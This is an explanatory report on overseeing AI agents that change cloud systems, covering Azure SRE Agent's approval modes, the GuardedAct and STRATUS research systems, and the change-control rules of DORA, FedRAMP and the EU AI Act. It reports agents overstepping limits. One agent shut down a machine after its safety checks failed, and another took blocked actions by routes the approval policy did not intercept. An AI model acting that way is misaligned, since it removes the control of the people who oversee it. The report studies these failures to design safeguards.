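Sharing one agent among many people creates another risk, because a junior employee could ask it to do something that the employee isn't allowed to do. Under Mehta and Agarwal's rule, the agent should do only what both the requester's permissions and its environment allow, so the environment may narrow the requester's authority but never widen it. Kiro apparently had all of the requester's permissions.

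If its own permissions don't allow a change, the Azure agent can still ask an administrator to let it use theirs for that operation, after which it returns to its own. The administrator must decide each time, whereas Kiro had its operator's permissions from the start.

### When a person is still asked

According to Mehta and Agarwal, the agent can currently read production systems without approval, but every change needs a person's approval and deletions are blocked. The product sold to customers is more flexible. The table draws on Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* and its guide to the agent's two main modes.

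| Action | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read settings and logs | No approval | No approval |
| Change an Azure resource | An administrator approves | No approval |
| Send an email or query an outside source | No approval by default | No approval by default |
| Do something its own identity can't | An administrator lends permissions | An administrator lends permissions |
| Delete a resource or run a Key Vault command | Blocked | Blocked |

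A new agent starts in review mode, but Microsoft sets each new incident plan or scheduled task to autonomous mode by default. Microsoft's guide recommends review mode for production incidents and security alerts, so a customer creating a plan for production would have to change the default to follow that recommendation.

Microsoft also advises customers to start in review mode for two to four weeks, then switch to autonomous mode for the kinds of change they consistently approve. But a team could approve every proposal because of approval fatigue, or because the agent happened to make no mistakes during the trial. If 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong and a team reviews 30 of them, there is about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that all 30 are right, so even a perfectly attentive team would find no errors.

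Mehta and Agarwal argue against approving every step partly because an agent can make hundreds of tool calls during one incident. In an invented example with 300 calls, spending 30 seconds reviewing each one would take two and a half hours. If nobody reviewed them and each call had an independent 0.1% chance of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful call would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Most calls only read data, so reviewing just the calls that make changes takes much less time. Microsoft is building a separate check to decide which changes are safe enough to run unattended, but the engineers call this the least settled part of their design.

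### The results Microsoft reports

*How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reported that the agent had handled more than 35,000 incidents on its own inside Microsoft in nine months and saved developers over 50,000 hours. That is about 86 minutes per incident if all the savings came from those incidents.

Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (August 2026) reports that the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, with "up to 50%" resolved without a person. Half would be 750,000, more than 20 times the April figure. The 50% may describe only the best-performing services, or Microsoft may have counted differently.

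It is also unclear how the agent could resolve so many incidents alone if every production change needs approval. Many alerts may need no change, for example because they are duplicates or false alarms. Some teams may also use autonomous mode.

AbdulAziz reports that teams at Azure App Service, which runs customers' websites, cut the time to contain an incident to 3 minutes, from an average of 40.5 hours when people worked without an agent. A few long incidents can dominate such an average. For example, if 90 incidents take half an hour each and 10 take 400 hours each, the average is about 40.5 hours. An agent that handled only the 90 short ones, in 3 minutes each, would save 27 minutes per incident, which is useful but much less than the reported figures suggest.

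Neither publication reports how often the agent made a wrong change or how often engineers reversed one. The results show that the agent does a lot of work and probably saves time, but without those figures readers can't tell whether its limits keep customers safe.

### A permitted change that is wrong

Mehta and Agarwal describe one failure that neither the proxy nor the isolated machine could have stopped, because the agent stole no credential and sent no data outside. The agent's job was to *deallocate* unneeded virtual machines, which shuts them down and releases their hardware. It had to complete five safety checks first. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. Instead of stopping, the agent shut the machine down because it remembered a similar case in which deallocation had been safe. The agent had permission to deallocate machines, but that memory was not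 adequate grounds for deallocating this one.

Let *L*(*P*) be everything the agent is permitted to do, and *G* the set of actions that would be right in the current circumstances. Environment limits can keep the agent inside *L*(*P*). They can't prevent the actions in

*L*(*P*) \ *G*,

which are permitted but wrong. Narrower permissions make this set smaller. They rarely empty it, because *G* changes with the facts. On Monday a machine may be idle, and by Tuesday a payroll program may need it.

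The finance role's unused permission is a similar case. Even if a perfectly isolated agent used a single-use credential to remove only that permission, and every limit worked as designed, the annual accounts would still fail in January.

A fixed rule could have prevented the deallocation by requiring fresh results from all five checks before the proxy released a credential. But this kind of rule can protect the finance role only if someone has recorded what the archive is for.

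The limits can also have gaps. Mehta and Agarwal report that the agent shut down the machine by a route the approval policy never intercepted. They recently fixed another flaw that let the agent perform a blocked action through a different tool. According to Microsoft, an administrator can also write a *hook*, a small custom check, to permit an action that a global rule denies. Azure SRE Agent logs each such override.

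#### Opening a database to restore a website

In a 2026 Microsoft demonstration, a web application had lost its connection to a database, and the agent offered three ways to restore it. The fastest was to turn on public network access and admit traffic from Azure services, which the agent labeled as suitable for a quick repair outside production. A stricter option admitted only the application's own addresses, and the safest used a private connection. The presenter approved the fastest option, and the agent loosened the database's access settings.

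This was a reasonable choice for a demonstration but would have been a poor one for a production database of customer records, because the Azure services setting also admits connections from other Azure customers' systems. The database's own login then becomes the main protection against unauthorized access. The agent's credentials, network route and approval would have been valid in both cases.

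The comparison of options gave the approver the information needed to choose well, but an engineer with a broken website at 3 a.m. may still pick the fastest repair and forget to tighten access later. The agent may not be able to undo the whole repair either. Microsoft says the agent never runs Azure commands that delete or remove something. This ban protects data well, but it can also leave access open because, taken literally, it lets the agent create a firewall rule or grant somebody a role but not delete either afterwards. The agent could turn public network access off again, since that only changes a setting, but a person would have to remove the firewall rule.

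An expiry time would help with temporary repairs like this one. The company could set the database's public access to turn off after four hours unless somebody extends it, and assign someone to remove the leftover rule. If the website then fails again, the team will at least know that nobody has finished the permanent repair.

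## Scoring a change to decide whether a person must approve it

With Azure SRE Agent, the type of action and the customer's chosen mode determine whether a person must approve a change. A system could instead score each proposed change and ask a person to approve only the risky ones. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, GuardedAct. It simulates a repair, estimates how much the repair would disrupt healthy services, and weighs that against how easily engineers could undo the repair.

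### How GuardedAct calculates the score

GuardedAct repairs online services made up of many small programs that call one another. A language model reads a diagnosis of the fault and proposes a ranked list of repairs. It can propose only five types: restarting a service, draining it (moving its work elsewhere), shifting traffic, limiting the rate of requests, or restoring an earlier configuration.

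A simulator then tries each repair on a simplified copy of the system. It replays the last five minutes of measurements and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than 5 percentage points higher. The blast radius of a repair is

*B* = the sum of *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s*) over the affected services *s*,

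where *w*(*s*) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*(*s*) is the fraction of the simulated minute for which it is degraded. The sum covers services up to three calls away from the one under repair.

The score, called *rollback confidence*, is

RC = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*).

*B*max is the largest blast radius among the proposed repairs, and *r* is how easily engineers can undo this type of repair, from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues set *r* for each type using 30 recovery records labeled by people. By default, a repair runs unattended if RC is at least 0.6. Otherwise, a person must approve it.

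Suppose a restart would degrade a login service (weight 1) for half the minute and a search service (weight 0.5) for a fifth of it. Then *B* is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Restarts have an *r* of 0.1. If the most disruptive proposal has a *B* of 1.2, the restart's score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and a person must approve it.

The formula can be rearranged to show when each type of repair needs approval at the default threshold.

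| Type of repair | *r* | A person must approve it if *B* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier configuration | 0.90 | Never |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% of *B*max |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 57% of *B*max |
| Drain a service | 0.20 | 50% of *B*max |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 44% of *B*max |

A return to an earlier configuration always runs unattended. Even if it has the largest blast radius of all the proposals, its score is 1 − 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. The score can never fall below *r*, so a change with a high *r* scores high no matter how much disruption is predicted.

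Another problem is that each repair's score depends on the worst proposal in the list. If the model adds a reckless proposal with a *B* of 5 to the list in the example, the restart's score rises from 0.55 to about 0.89, and it runs without approval although it is no safer. If the restart were the only proposal, it would score 0.1 and need approval even if it disrupted almost nothing. A company could avoid both results by replacing *B*max with a fixed limit and sending every repair above that limit to a person, whatever its *r*.

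### The test on a simulated social network

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network. They introduced five faults, 100 times each: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, an invalid rate limit and random network delays. The table compares GuardedAct with a model that carried out its own repairs directly, a set of fixed rules, and a model limited to the five repair types but with no simulation or approval gate.

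| Measure | Direct execution | Fixed rules | Five repair types only | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy services damaged | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Trials that recovered within 5 minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Rollbacks that succeeded when needed | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |

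More than half of the reduction in damage came from restricting the model to five types of repair, which is much simpler than building a simulator. Direct execution did the most damage in the memory-leak trials, at 35%, because the model's restarts disrupted three other services. Even with GuardedAct, one rollback in ten failed.

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the damage from 12% to below 2%. It also raised the share of actions sent to people from 5% to 80% and lowered the recovery rate from 94% to 65%. A team that had to approve four out of five repairs would probably develop approval fatigue, so the damage in practice could be higher than the test suggests.

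These results are weak evidence because they come from one paper and one small demonstration system, and some of the figures conflict. Damage at a threshold of 0.6 is 5.2% in the main results, but the text says it is below 4% for every threshold from 0.55 to 0.70. Removing the gate reportedly lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, yet loosening it to 0.3 raised recovery. Cai and colleagues also don't explain who reviewed the escalated repairs, and an average recovery time of about a minute leaves little time for human review.

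None of the five faults involved access rights or encryption. The formula is still a useful illustration because its two factors, blast radius and ease of rollback, are the ones companies often use to decide what to automate.

### A simple reversal can still do harm

The job that closed Azure's storage accounts in February 2026 changed one setting, which engineers could change back, so someone assigning an *r* to it would probably have chosen a high value. With an *r* of 0.9, the job would have run unattended even if the simulator had predicted a huge outage.

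The reversal would have passed too. Restoring anonymous access returned the system to an earlier configuration, and by default GuardedAct never sends that type of repair to a person for approval. A simulator that replays five minutes of measurements and projects one minute ahead would probably not have predicted the surge of blocked work that then overloaded the managed identity service.

The earlier test of when review is worthwhile uses *H*, the harm done by a wrong change. For a change that engineers later reverse,

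*H* = *h* × *t* + *U*,

where *h* is the harm per hour while the wrong setting is in force, *t* is the number of hours until engineers reverse it, and *U* is the harm done by the reversal. Suppose *h* is $20,000 and *U* is $60,000. If engineers reverse the change after half an hour, it costs $70,000, and after six hours it costs $180,000. Its *r* is the same in both cases. The real difference could be larger, because *U* often grows with *t* as blocked work piles up.

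Some rollbacks work as planned. In the Azure gateway incident of September 30, 2026, an earlier change had slowed the overloaded control service. Microsoft began reversing that change at 01:15 UTC, checked the result in one region, and ended the disruption everywhere by 02:15. This rollback made the overloaded service faster, whereas the February one sent it more work, so engineers can check which effect a rollback will have before approving it.

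Some of the gateways had also recovered automatically. After failing to fetch their settings for about 30 minutes, they loaded a locally stored copy of the last settings known to work. Automatically restoring old settings is riskier for access rights, because it may bring back a permission that somebody has since removed for good reason.

### Undoing whatever makes things worse

GuardedAct tries to predict damage before a repair runs. STRATUS, a system developed by researchers at the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM, instead lets an agent try repairs on the live system and undoes those that leave it worse off. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measure how bad the system's condition is with a severity score:

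*μ* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*.

*A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each counts. If the whole system is down, *μ* is infinite.

Each attempt at a repair has three steps:

1. STRATUS records the current state of the system.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
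3. STRATUS measures *μ* again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, a separate undo agent restores the recorded state.

Since no attempt can end with a higher *μ* than it started with, the system never ends up worse than when the agent began. Chen and colleagues prove this under two main assumptions, that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time.

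The guarantee covers the state after each attempt, but not during it. In an example from the paper, a faulty repair raises *μ* from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Chen and colleagues call the middle values "hidden" because other agents don't see them, but customers could still experience the outage.

#### How the undo works

STRATUS keeps a list of the agent's changes and reverses them starting with the latest. The order matters when one change depends on another. For example, if an agent creates a role and then assigns it to a program, the undo should unassign the role before deleting it.

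STRATUS blocks any action it cannot undo, and replaces some destructive actions with reversible ones. When the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead. Security software could similarly disable an access key instead of deleting it, or save the list of everyone who holds a policy before detaching it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not catch every destructive action, and that a perfect undo is still difficult when a change affects an application's own data or an outside system.

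#### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures, using GPT-4o. It solved 69.2% of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, while the next best agent solved 46.2%. It also solved 50.0% of the 18 in ITBench, where the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2%.

The ITBench result probably overstates how well STRATUS would do in practice. STRATUS succeeded on eight of the problems by restarting the failed programs, which worked because the test software could no longer track those programs and stopped causing the fault. Chen and colleagues note that a restart may not fix a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting.

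In a separate comparison on the 13 AIOpsLab problems, STRATUS solved 2 with only one attempt per problem, 3 when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts, and 9 when it could also undo them. Failed repairs had evidently left the system harder to fix. Newer models may succeed more often on the first attempt, which would make undo less important for solving problems, but it would still limit the harm from mistakes.

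STRATUS needed at least one retry in over 80% of the problems and at least five in over 30%. It took an average of 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with less than four for the next best agent. In a live system, customers might experience several failed repairs before one worked. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, recommends rules that allow agents' actions to be rolled back, and checking those actions against the live system.

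#### When the severity score misses the harm

Suppose an online shop can't load its product pictures because somebody removed a permission. An agent makes the storage bucket public, so the pictures load and the alerts stop. The severity score falls from 12 to 0, so STRATUS keeps the change. If the bucket also holds customers' invoices, anyone on the internet can now read them. The score doesn't reflect this exposure because it counts only alerts, broken guarantees and unhealthy machines.

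A company could add a second condition for keeping a repair. STRATUS would keep the repair only if a solver found that it allows no previously denied requests, or if a person had approved the ones it does allow.

The system can also measure its health too early. In the September incident, Azure marked restarted gateways as healthy before they had recovered all their settings. The update then moved on to the backup gateways, and some customers temporarily lost both connections. An agent that checks *μ* too soon could keep a harmful repair. If the repair breaks a job that runs once a year, there may be no alert for months.

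#### When somebody else changes the same setting

An undo can also erase someone else's work. Suppose STRATUS records an access policy at 14:00 and starts a repair that edits it. At 14:03, a security engineer removes an attacker's access from the same policy. At 14:05, the repair fails and the undo restores the 14:00 version, which gives the attacker access again. STRATUS prevents its own agents from making changes at the same time, but it can't prevent the engineer from doing so.

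*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict between two agents. One is trying to delete a virtual machine permanently, and the other is trying to delete and recreate it. If the second agent deletes the machine first, the first agent's request fails. The first agent then retries until the replacement exists and deletes the replacement.

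Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver to prevent such conflicts. It checks each request against a shared record of resources and work in progress before the request reaches the cloud provider. Conflicting requests wait or are refused, while unrelated ones can run at the same time. For the access policy, a simpler safeguard would be to compare the live version with the agent's last edit before undoing anything. If they differ, somebody else has changed the policy, and a person should decide what to restore.

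### Trying a change in a copy first

Testing a repair in a copy of the system keeps failed attempts from affecting customers. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents experiment in a separate test account and then write the working procedure as a program, which other software can check before it runs in production. In the paper's small study, four early agents completed 33% to 67% of attempts to update virtual machines. Most of the agents had trouble with a change of machine type that requires deleting the machine and creating a new one. A trial in a test account would reveal that requirement before the agent deleted anything important.

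*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) tested this approach for responding to cyberattacks. A planning program decides which server to repair first, and a language model writes the commands. The system tries the commands in a *digital twin*, a virtual replica of the real system, before using them on the real servers. Possible responses include shutting down machines and updating access policies.

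On a network of five servers under three kinds of attack, the system raised the recovery rate by 33.6% compared with leading language models and cut the time to carry out the recovery by 15.1%. Those figures reflect the planning program and a specially trained model as well as the twin, so they don't show how much the trial runs contributed.

A twin is more useful if it can reproduce difficult conditions. *CSLE* (2026) describes a platform that tests security strategies in a twin under different attacks, workloads and network delays. Before Azure's February rollback, a twin that included six hours of waiting work could have shown what would happen when that work resumed.

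#### What a copy leaves out

A full copy of a large cloud system is expensive, so many developers use *emulators*, programs that imitate a provider's services on an ordinary computer. Mazhar, Alam and colleagues explain in *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* that developers adopted them partly because every test on the real cloud costs money.

Emulators cover only part of the cloud. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most advanced emulator imitated 95 of more than 240 AWS services, many of them only partly. For AWS's network firewall service, it supported 5 of 45 commands. It could create a firewall but not delete one, so an agent could not rehearse undoing the change.

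The emulator could also give wrong answers. It let users delete a private network that still had an internet gateway attached, which AWS does not allow. That error would be fairly harmless in production, because the command would fail. Wrongly refusing a request would be more dangerous for access rights, since an agent could conclude that a bucket was closed when it was open. Bhatnagar and colleagues propose having language models write emulators from the providers' documentation, then comparing them with the real cloud to find such differences.

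A partial copy can mislead in other ways. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent working with a program connected to a database. If the agent copies only the program, its trial changes reach the real database, and if it copies only the database, the program keeps using outdated information. Access rights have the same problem on a larger scale. In the invented retailer example, a copy of the retailer's account would not include the delivery company's program, so a trial of the new encryption key could succeed even though the change would leave the drivers without a stock list.

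Copying real customer records into a test account creates another place they could leak from. Made-up records avoid this risk, but the team must still copy the real access rules and key policies exactly, or the trial won't show who would lose access.

#### Choosing between several trials

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a way for agents to try several solutions at once on a computer. Each attempt runs in its own isolated branch with its own view of the files. The first branch to finish successfully replaces the original, and the computer discards the others. The method covers local files and programs, not cloud settings.

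Accepting the first repair that works would be a poor rule for access changes. If a program can't read a bucket, making the bucket public may be the quickest repair to find and test. Identifying the one missing permission takes longer, but granting only that permission exposes far less. It would be better to let all the branches finish, then choose the working repair that newly allows the fewest requests, or show a person the two narrowest ones.

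### Harms that an undo cannot repair

An undo restores settings, but it can't take back what people and programs did while the wrong settings were in force.

| Mistake | What an undo restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A bucket of customer records becomes public | The private setting | Copies that strangers downloaded |
| A thief's identity gains administrator rights | The old permissions | Keys and accounts the thief created, and data the thief read |
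| A database runs without encryption for a day | Encryption of the live database | Unencrypted backups made that day |
| A new key policy blocks security alarms | Delivery of new alarms | Attacks that nobody noticed in the meantime |
| A needed permission disappears | The permission | Missed deadlines and lost sales |

Encrypting a file after a leak doesn't protect the copies that other people already have. Whether the company can limit the damage depends on what leaked. It can change a stolen password so that the thief's copy is useless, but it has no such remedy for a patient's diagnosis. Access logs may show that nobody opened the files while they were public, but only if the company was already recording that kind of access.

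Some encryption mistakes, such as permanently deleting a key that is still needed, destroy data rather than expose it, and restoring every setting doesn't bring the data back.

GuardedAct's formula would give some of these mistakes a perfect score. Making a bucket public doesn't slow any service or cause errors, so *B* is 0 and RC is 1, even if somebody sets *r* to 0 because leaked data can't be recovered. Removing the finance role's permission to read the invoice archive in April would also score 1, because no program needs the archive during the simulated minute. (If none of the proposals disrupts anything, *B*max is 0 too and the formula has no defined value.)

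To score access changes, a company would need to measure different things. For a change that widens access, it could count the newly allowed readers and consider how sensitive the data are. For one that narrows access, it could check at least a year of past use instead of five minutes. It would also have to set *r* for the data involved, because the same change to a public setting is easy to reverse for a bucket of product pictures but impossible to fully reverse for medical records.

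## What rules on change control require

A company could use a risk score to decide which changes wait for human review, but the law limits that choice in some industries. Financial firms in the EU must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which aims to keep their computer systems secure and working. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) is in force and sets detailed rules, including those on system changes, access rights and encryption. Regulation Tomorrow reports that a May 2025 correction amended Article 22, on incident policies, but not the articles discussed here.

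### Who approves a change

Article 17 of the regulation covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and "security parameters". A firm must keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and carry them out. The Commission explains in the introduction that this separation prevents conflicts of interest, and that changes carry risks "regardless of their scale".

The firm's procedures must also include controlled testing, a check that the change meets security requirements, and a record of the change's purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome. The firm also needs a fallback procedure for aborting the change or recovering if it fails, with someone responsible for carrying it out.

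A firm can make an emergency change first, with adequate safeguards, but must document, reassess and approve it afterwards. Article 17 doesn't define an emergency or set a deadline for the later approval. A firm would benefit from setting its own deadline, such as the end of the next working day, because it could otherwise end up approving a lockout weeks after it happened.

Article 17 doesn't explicitly require a human approver. A bank could argue that a checking program run by its risk department is independent of an agent run by its security team. It would be much harder to argue that for a second copy of the agent's model run by the same team. Even an independent approver gives little protection if engineers can bypass it, as apparently happened with Amazon's two-person sign-off.

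Some smaller firms follow simplified rules. They still need a procedure for recording and testing all changes, according to the copy of Article 38 in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*.

### A permission removed at 2 a.m.

Suppose the finance role from the earlier example belongs to a bank. At 02:00 on April 9, the security team's agent finds that the role hasn't used its permission to read the invoice archive in 90 days, and removes that permission. The agent keeps a full log and can restore the permission in seconds. But the agent both proposed and made the change, without independent approval.

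The bank could call the removal an emergency, but this would be hard to justify for a permission that has been unused for three months. The emergency procedure would fit well if the agent had instead disabled a key that had just appeared on a public website, because a thief may use such a key within minutes.

A better argument is that the removal was ordinary account management, which the regulation covers in separate rules. Under Article 21, a firm must withdraw access "without undue delay" when an employee leaves or no longer needs it. It must update access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. The regulation also calls for automated tools to manage accounts and privileged access where feasible and appropriate.

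The regulation doesn't draw a clear line between withdrawing someone's access and changing a security parameter. The argument for treating a withdrawal as account management is strongest when an employee leaves, because the personnel record determines whether the access should end. The argument is weaker for the finance role, because the legal test is whether the role still needs the permission, and the agent checked only whether anyone had used it recently.

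A six-monthly review could lead to the same mistake. A reviewer who looks back six months would find the January run in March but not in September.

Article 4 of the regulation also requires a firm to record who owns each system or data store, which business functions it supports and what depends on it. If the archive's entry mentions the annual accounts, the agent could find this before removing anything. Even if the entry is out of date, the agent could use it to find out whom to ask.

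The simplest solution is for the agent to prepare the change at 02:00 and an independent approver to decide at 09:00. Even taking a few days to ask the finance team would probably not count as "undue delay", although the regulation doesn't define the term.

### Approving a class of changes in advance

Many companies approve routine changes as a class. Someone reviews the procedure once, and staff or software can then repeat it without further approval. Article 17 does not mention or prohibit this practice.

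A bank could point out that the article requires independent approvers but doesn't state that they must consider each change separately. Article 1 also requires firms to consider their size and risk profile when they design their procedures. If the risk department has approved a precisely defined class of changes, it has arguably approved every change in that class.

There are good arguments against this reading. Article 17 applies to "all changes", and its special provision for approving emergency changes afterwards implies that approval normally comes first. Someone who approves a whole class of changes also can't consider facts about an individual change, such as what the finance role does in January.

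A narrow class could probably satisfy Article 17, but the bank would be taking the risk that its supervisor disagrees. The definition matters a great deal. "Remove any permission unused for 90 days" would include both the finance role and a forgotten test account. A safer class might look like this:

- It covers only read permissions on test systems that nobody has used for 400 days.
- The system's owner has confirmed within the past six months that no yearly job needs them.
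- A fixed rule decides whether a change belongs to the class, and the agent can't edit that rule.
- The agent can make at most 20 changes a night and saves what it needs to restore each one.
- The approval expires after six months, or earlier if the bank changes the model or its data sources.

The class also needs a condition about data, because a job like Azure's in February 2026 can follow standard advice and still select the wrong targets. The approval could apply only while the exemption data are recent and the number of targets is close to normal.

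Two kinds of firm must also test their systems under simulated stress after significant changes: central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, and central securities depositories, which record who owns securities.

A bank also remains fully responsible for the services it buys from a cloud provider. Google, for example, automatically disables leaked keys by default. The bank can't approve each lockout, but it can decide in advance whether to keep the default, record its reasons and prepare a procedure for replacing disabled keys.

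### Encryption changes

Article 6 of the regulation requires a firm to have an encryption policy based on how sensitive its data are and on a risk assessment, so a firm need not encrypt everything in the same way. The policy has to cover stored data, data in transit and, where necessary, data in use. Software that only checks whether encryption is on can't determine whether a bucket meets this policy, because the policy may require a particular type of key.

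Article 7 covers keys from creation to destruction and requires protecting them against loss as well as theft. This supports keeping a person involved in deleting keys, because a fallback procedure usually can't undo a deletion.

Firms must also plan for advances in *cryptanalysis*, the study of how to break encryption. If a firm can't update its cryptography when necessary, it must adopt other protections, record them and explain why. This provision is meant for developments like the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. Under Article 17, a bank that uses an agent to replace an algorithm still needs independent approval, testing and a fallback, unless it can justify treating the replacement as an emergency.

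The regulation also requires a register of certificates, at least for systems that support critical or important functions. An up-to-date register would help the bank find what it has to replace.

### US federal requirements

FedRAMP is the US government program that assesses cloud services for use by federal agencies. Its newer process, FedRAMP 20x, relies on key security indicators, which are short statements of what a provider should achieve. FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) lists the current indicators for accounts. FedRAMP launched these indicators with its consolidated rules on June 24, 2026.

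One indicator calls for privileged accounts to be "disabled or otherwise secured in response to suspicious activity". It sets no deadline and doesn't require the response to be automatic. "Otherwise secured" could include partial restrictions, such as a quarantine or a second login check. A separate indicator does require automation for managing the lifecycle and privileges of all accounts, roles and groups. A provider could meet it with software that prepares changes, waits for approval, and then carries them out.

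FedRAMP links each indicator to related controls in SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under control CM-3, an organization decides which types of change to control formally, then reviews each proposed change of those types, approves or rejects it, and documents the decision. CM-3 gives US providers a clearer basis than Article 17 for treating some routine changes differently, because they decide what falls under formal control. They still have to justify their choices to an assessor.

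The controls on accounts are much more specific about time.

| Situation | Required or recommended response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An individual poses a significant risk | Disable the account within one hour of discovering the risk | FedRAMP moderate and high baselines, AC-2(13) |
| A temporary or emergency account is idle | Disable it automatically 24 hours after its last use | FedRAMP high baseline, AC-2(2) |
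| A customer-controlled account is idle | Remove or disable it after 35 days | Microsoft's advice for the high baseline |
| An EU financial firm's user no longer needs access | Withdraw it without undue delay | Regulation 2024/1774, Article 21 |

The one-hour limit comes from Cloudaware's *AC-2(13) Disable Accounts for High-risk Individuals (M)(H)*, which reproduces the FedRAMP control. The limits for idle accounts come from Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level*. The baselines in the table belong to FedRAMP's older process, which assesses providers control by control.

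The 35-day limit would be too short for an account that exists only to run the yearly invoice job. If the job ran on January 5, software would disable the account on February 9, and the next year's run would fail. The company would need a longer limit for such accounts, or a reminder to enable them before each run.

#### When an hour is too short for approval

If a provider discovers at 02:00 on a Saturday that an administrator is copying customer records without a good reason, the control requires the provider to disable the account by 03:00. An ordinary approval request could still be unanswered by then, and the account would stay active without approval.

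The provider could treat a manager's silence as approval. Its software could page the manager at 02:00 and lock the account at 02:30 unless the manager objects. The manager can then stop a mistaken lockout, but nobody has to be awake for the provider to meet the deadline. If records are leaving the system quickly, even half an hour may be too long, and the software should lock the account immediately.

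The hour starts when the provider discovers the risk, which may be after its software raises an alert. The provider therefore has some time to examine the evidence, but it would have a weak defense if it took all day to treat an obvious theft as suspicious.

An EU bank facing the same threat could lock the account under its emergency procedure and approve the change later. The shortest deadlines apply to cases that a firm can reasonably treat as emergencies, which reduces the conflict between acting quickly and getting approval first. Firms rarely have to remove old permissions within hours, so they usually have time to review the removal.

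Later approval also has a weakness, because the reviewer may simply sign the form if a lockout caused no complaints. A useful review would examine whether the account posed a real risk, who lost access and whether the lock should stay.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. It does not generally require a person to approve each action, and it does not cover AI agents outside the high-risk categories.

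One of those categories is safety components used to run critical infrastructure, including critical digital infrastructure. According to *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* on ai-act-law.eu, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. An agent that only manages access rights and encryption to protect data would therefore probably fall outside this category.

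The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples based on draft guidelines. It classifies an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data center as high-risk, but not one that monitors an energy grid's network for cyberattacks and alerts staff. The monitoring system works separately from the equipment that runs the grid, so the example doesn't establish whether an agent that can lock grid operators out would be high-risk. However, the exclusion in the recital depends on the system's purpose, regardless of whether it acts or only sends alerts.

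An agent that also repairs faults or manages capacity has more than a cybersecurity purpose, but that doesn't automatically make it high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent risks to health and safety or whose failure would endanger people or property. According to the amendment's introduction, systems intended only for automation or service efficiency don't perform a safety function.

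The part of the definition about failure could still apply to an agent that manages access to a power plant's controls, because a wrong lockout during a fault might endanger people. The agent's provider could cite the cybersecurity recital, but recitals help interpret a law and can't override its articles. An agent that manages access to a bank's invoice archive poses no comparable physical danger.

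The AI Act's exclusion for cybersecurity systems applies only to the critical infrastructure category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes these systems as outside scope "from a critical infrastructure perspective". The Act also lists some systems that monitor and evaluate employees as high-risk, so a tool that rates workers' behavior to decide whose access looks suspicious could still be high-risk.

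These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley, and postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure and employment. Companies that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever the system's risk category. For an access agent, this could include teaching approvers what they can't learn from a usage log, but the law doesn't require any particular level of knowledge.

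For most banks, the requirement for independent approval will therefore come from the financial rules, which apply whether a person, a script or a language model makes the change.

### What the national cybersecurity agencies advise

On May 1, 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It advises organizations to require human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records.

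The agencies don't list changes to access rights or encryption among these examples. They advise organizations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that standard, opening access to a storage bucket of medical records or deleting a production encryption key should need approval, because nobody can fully reverse the harm. Removing one unused permission from a test system probably shouldn't need approval.

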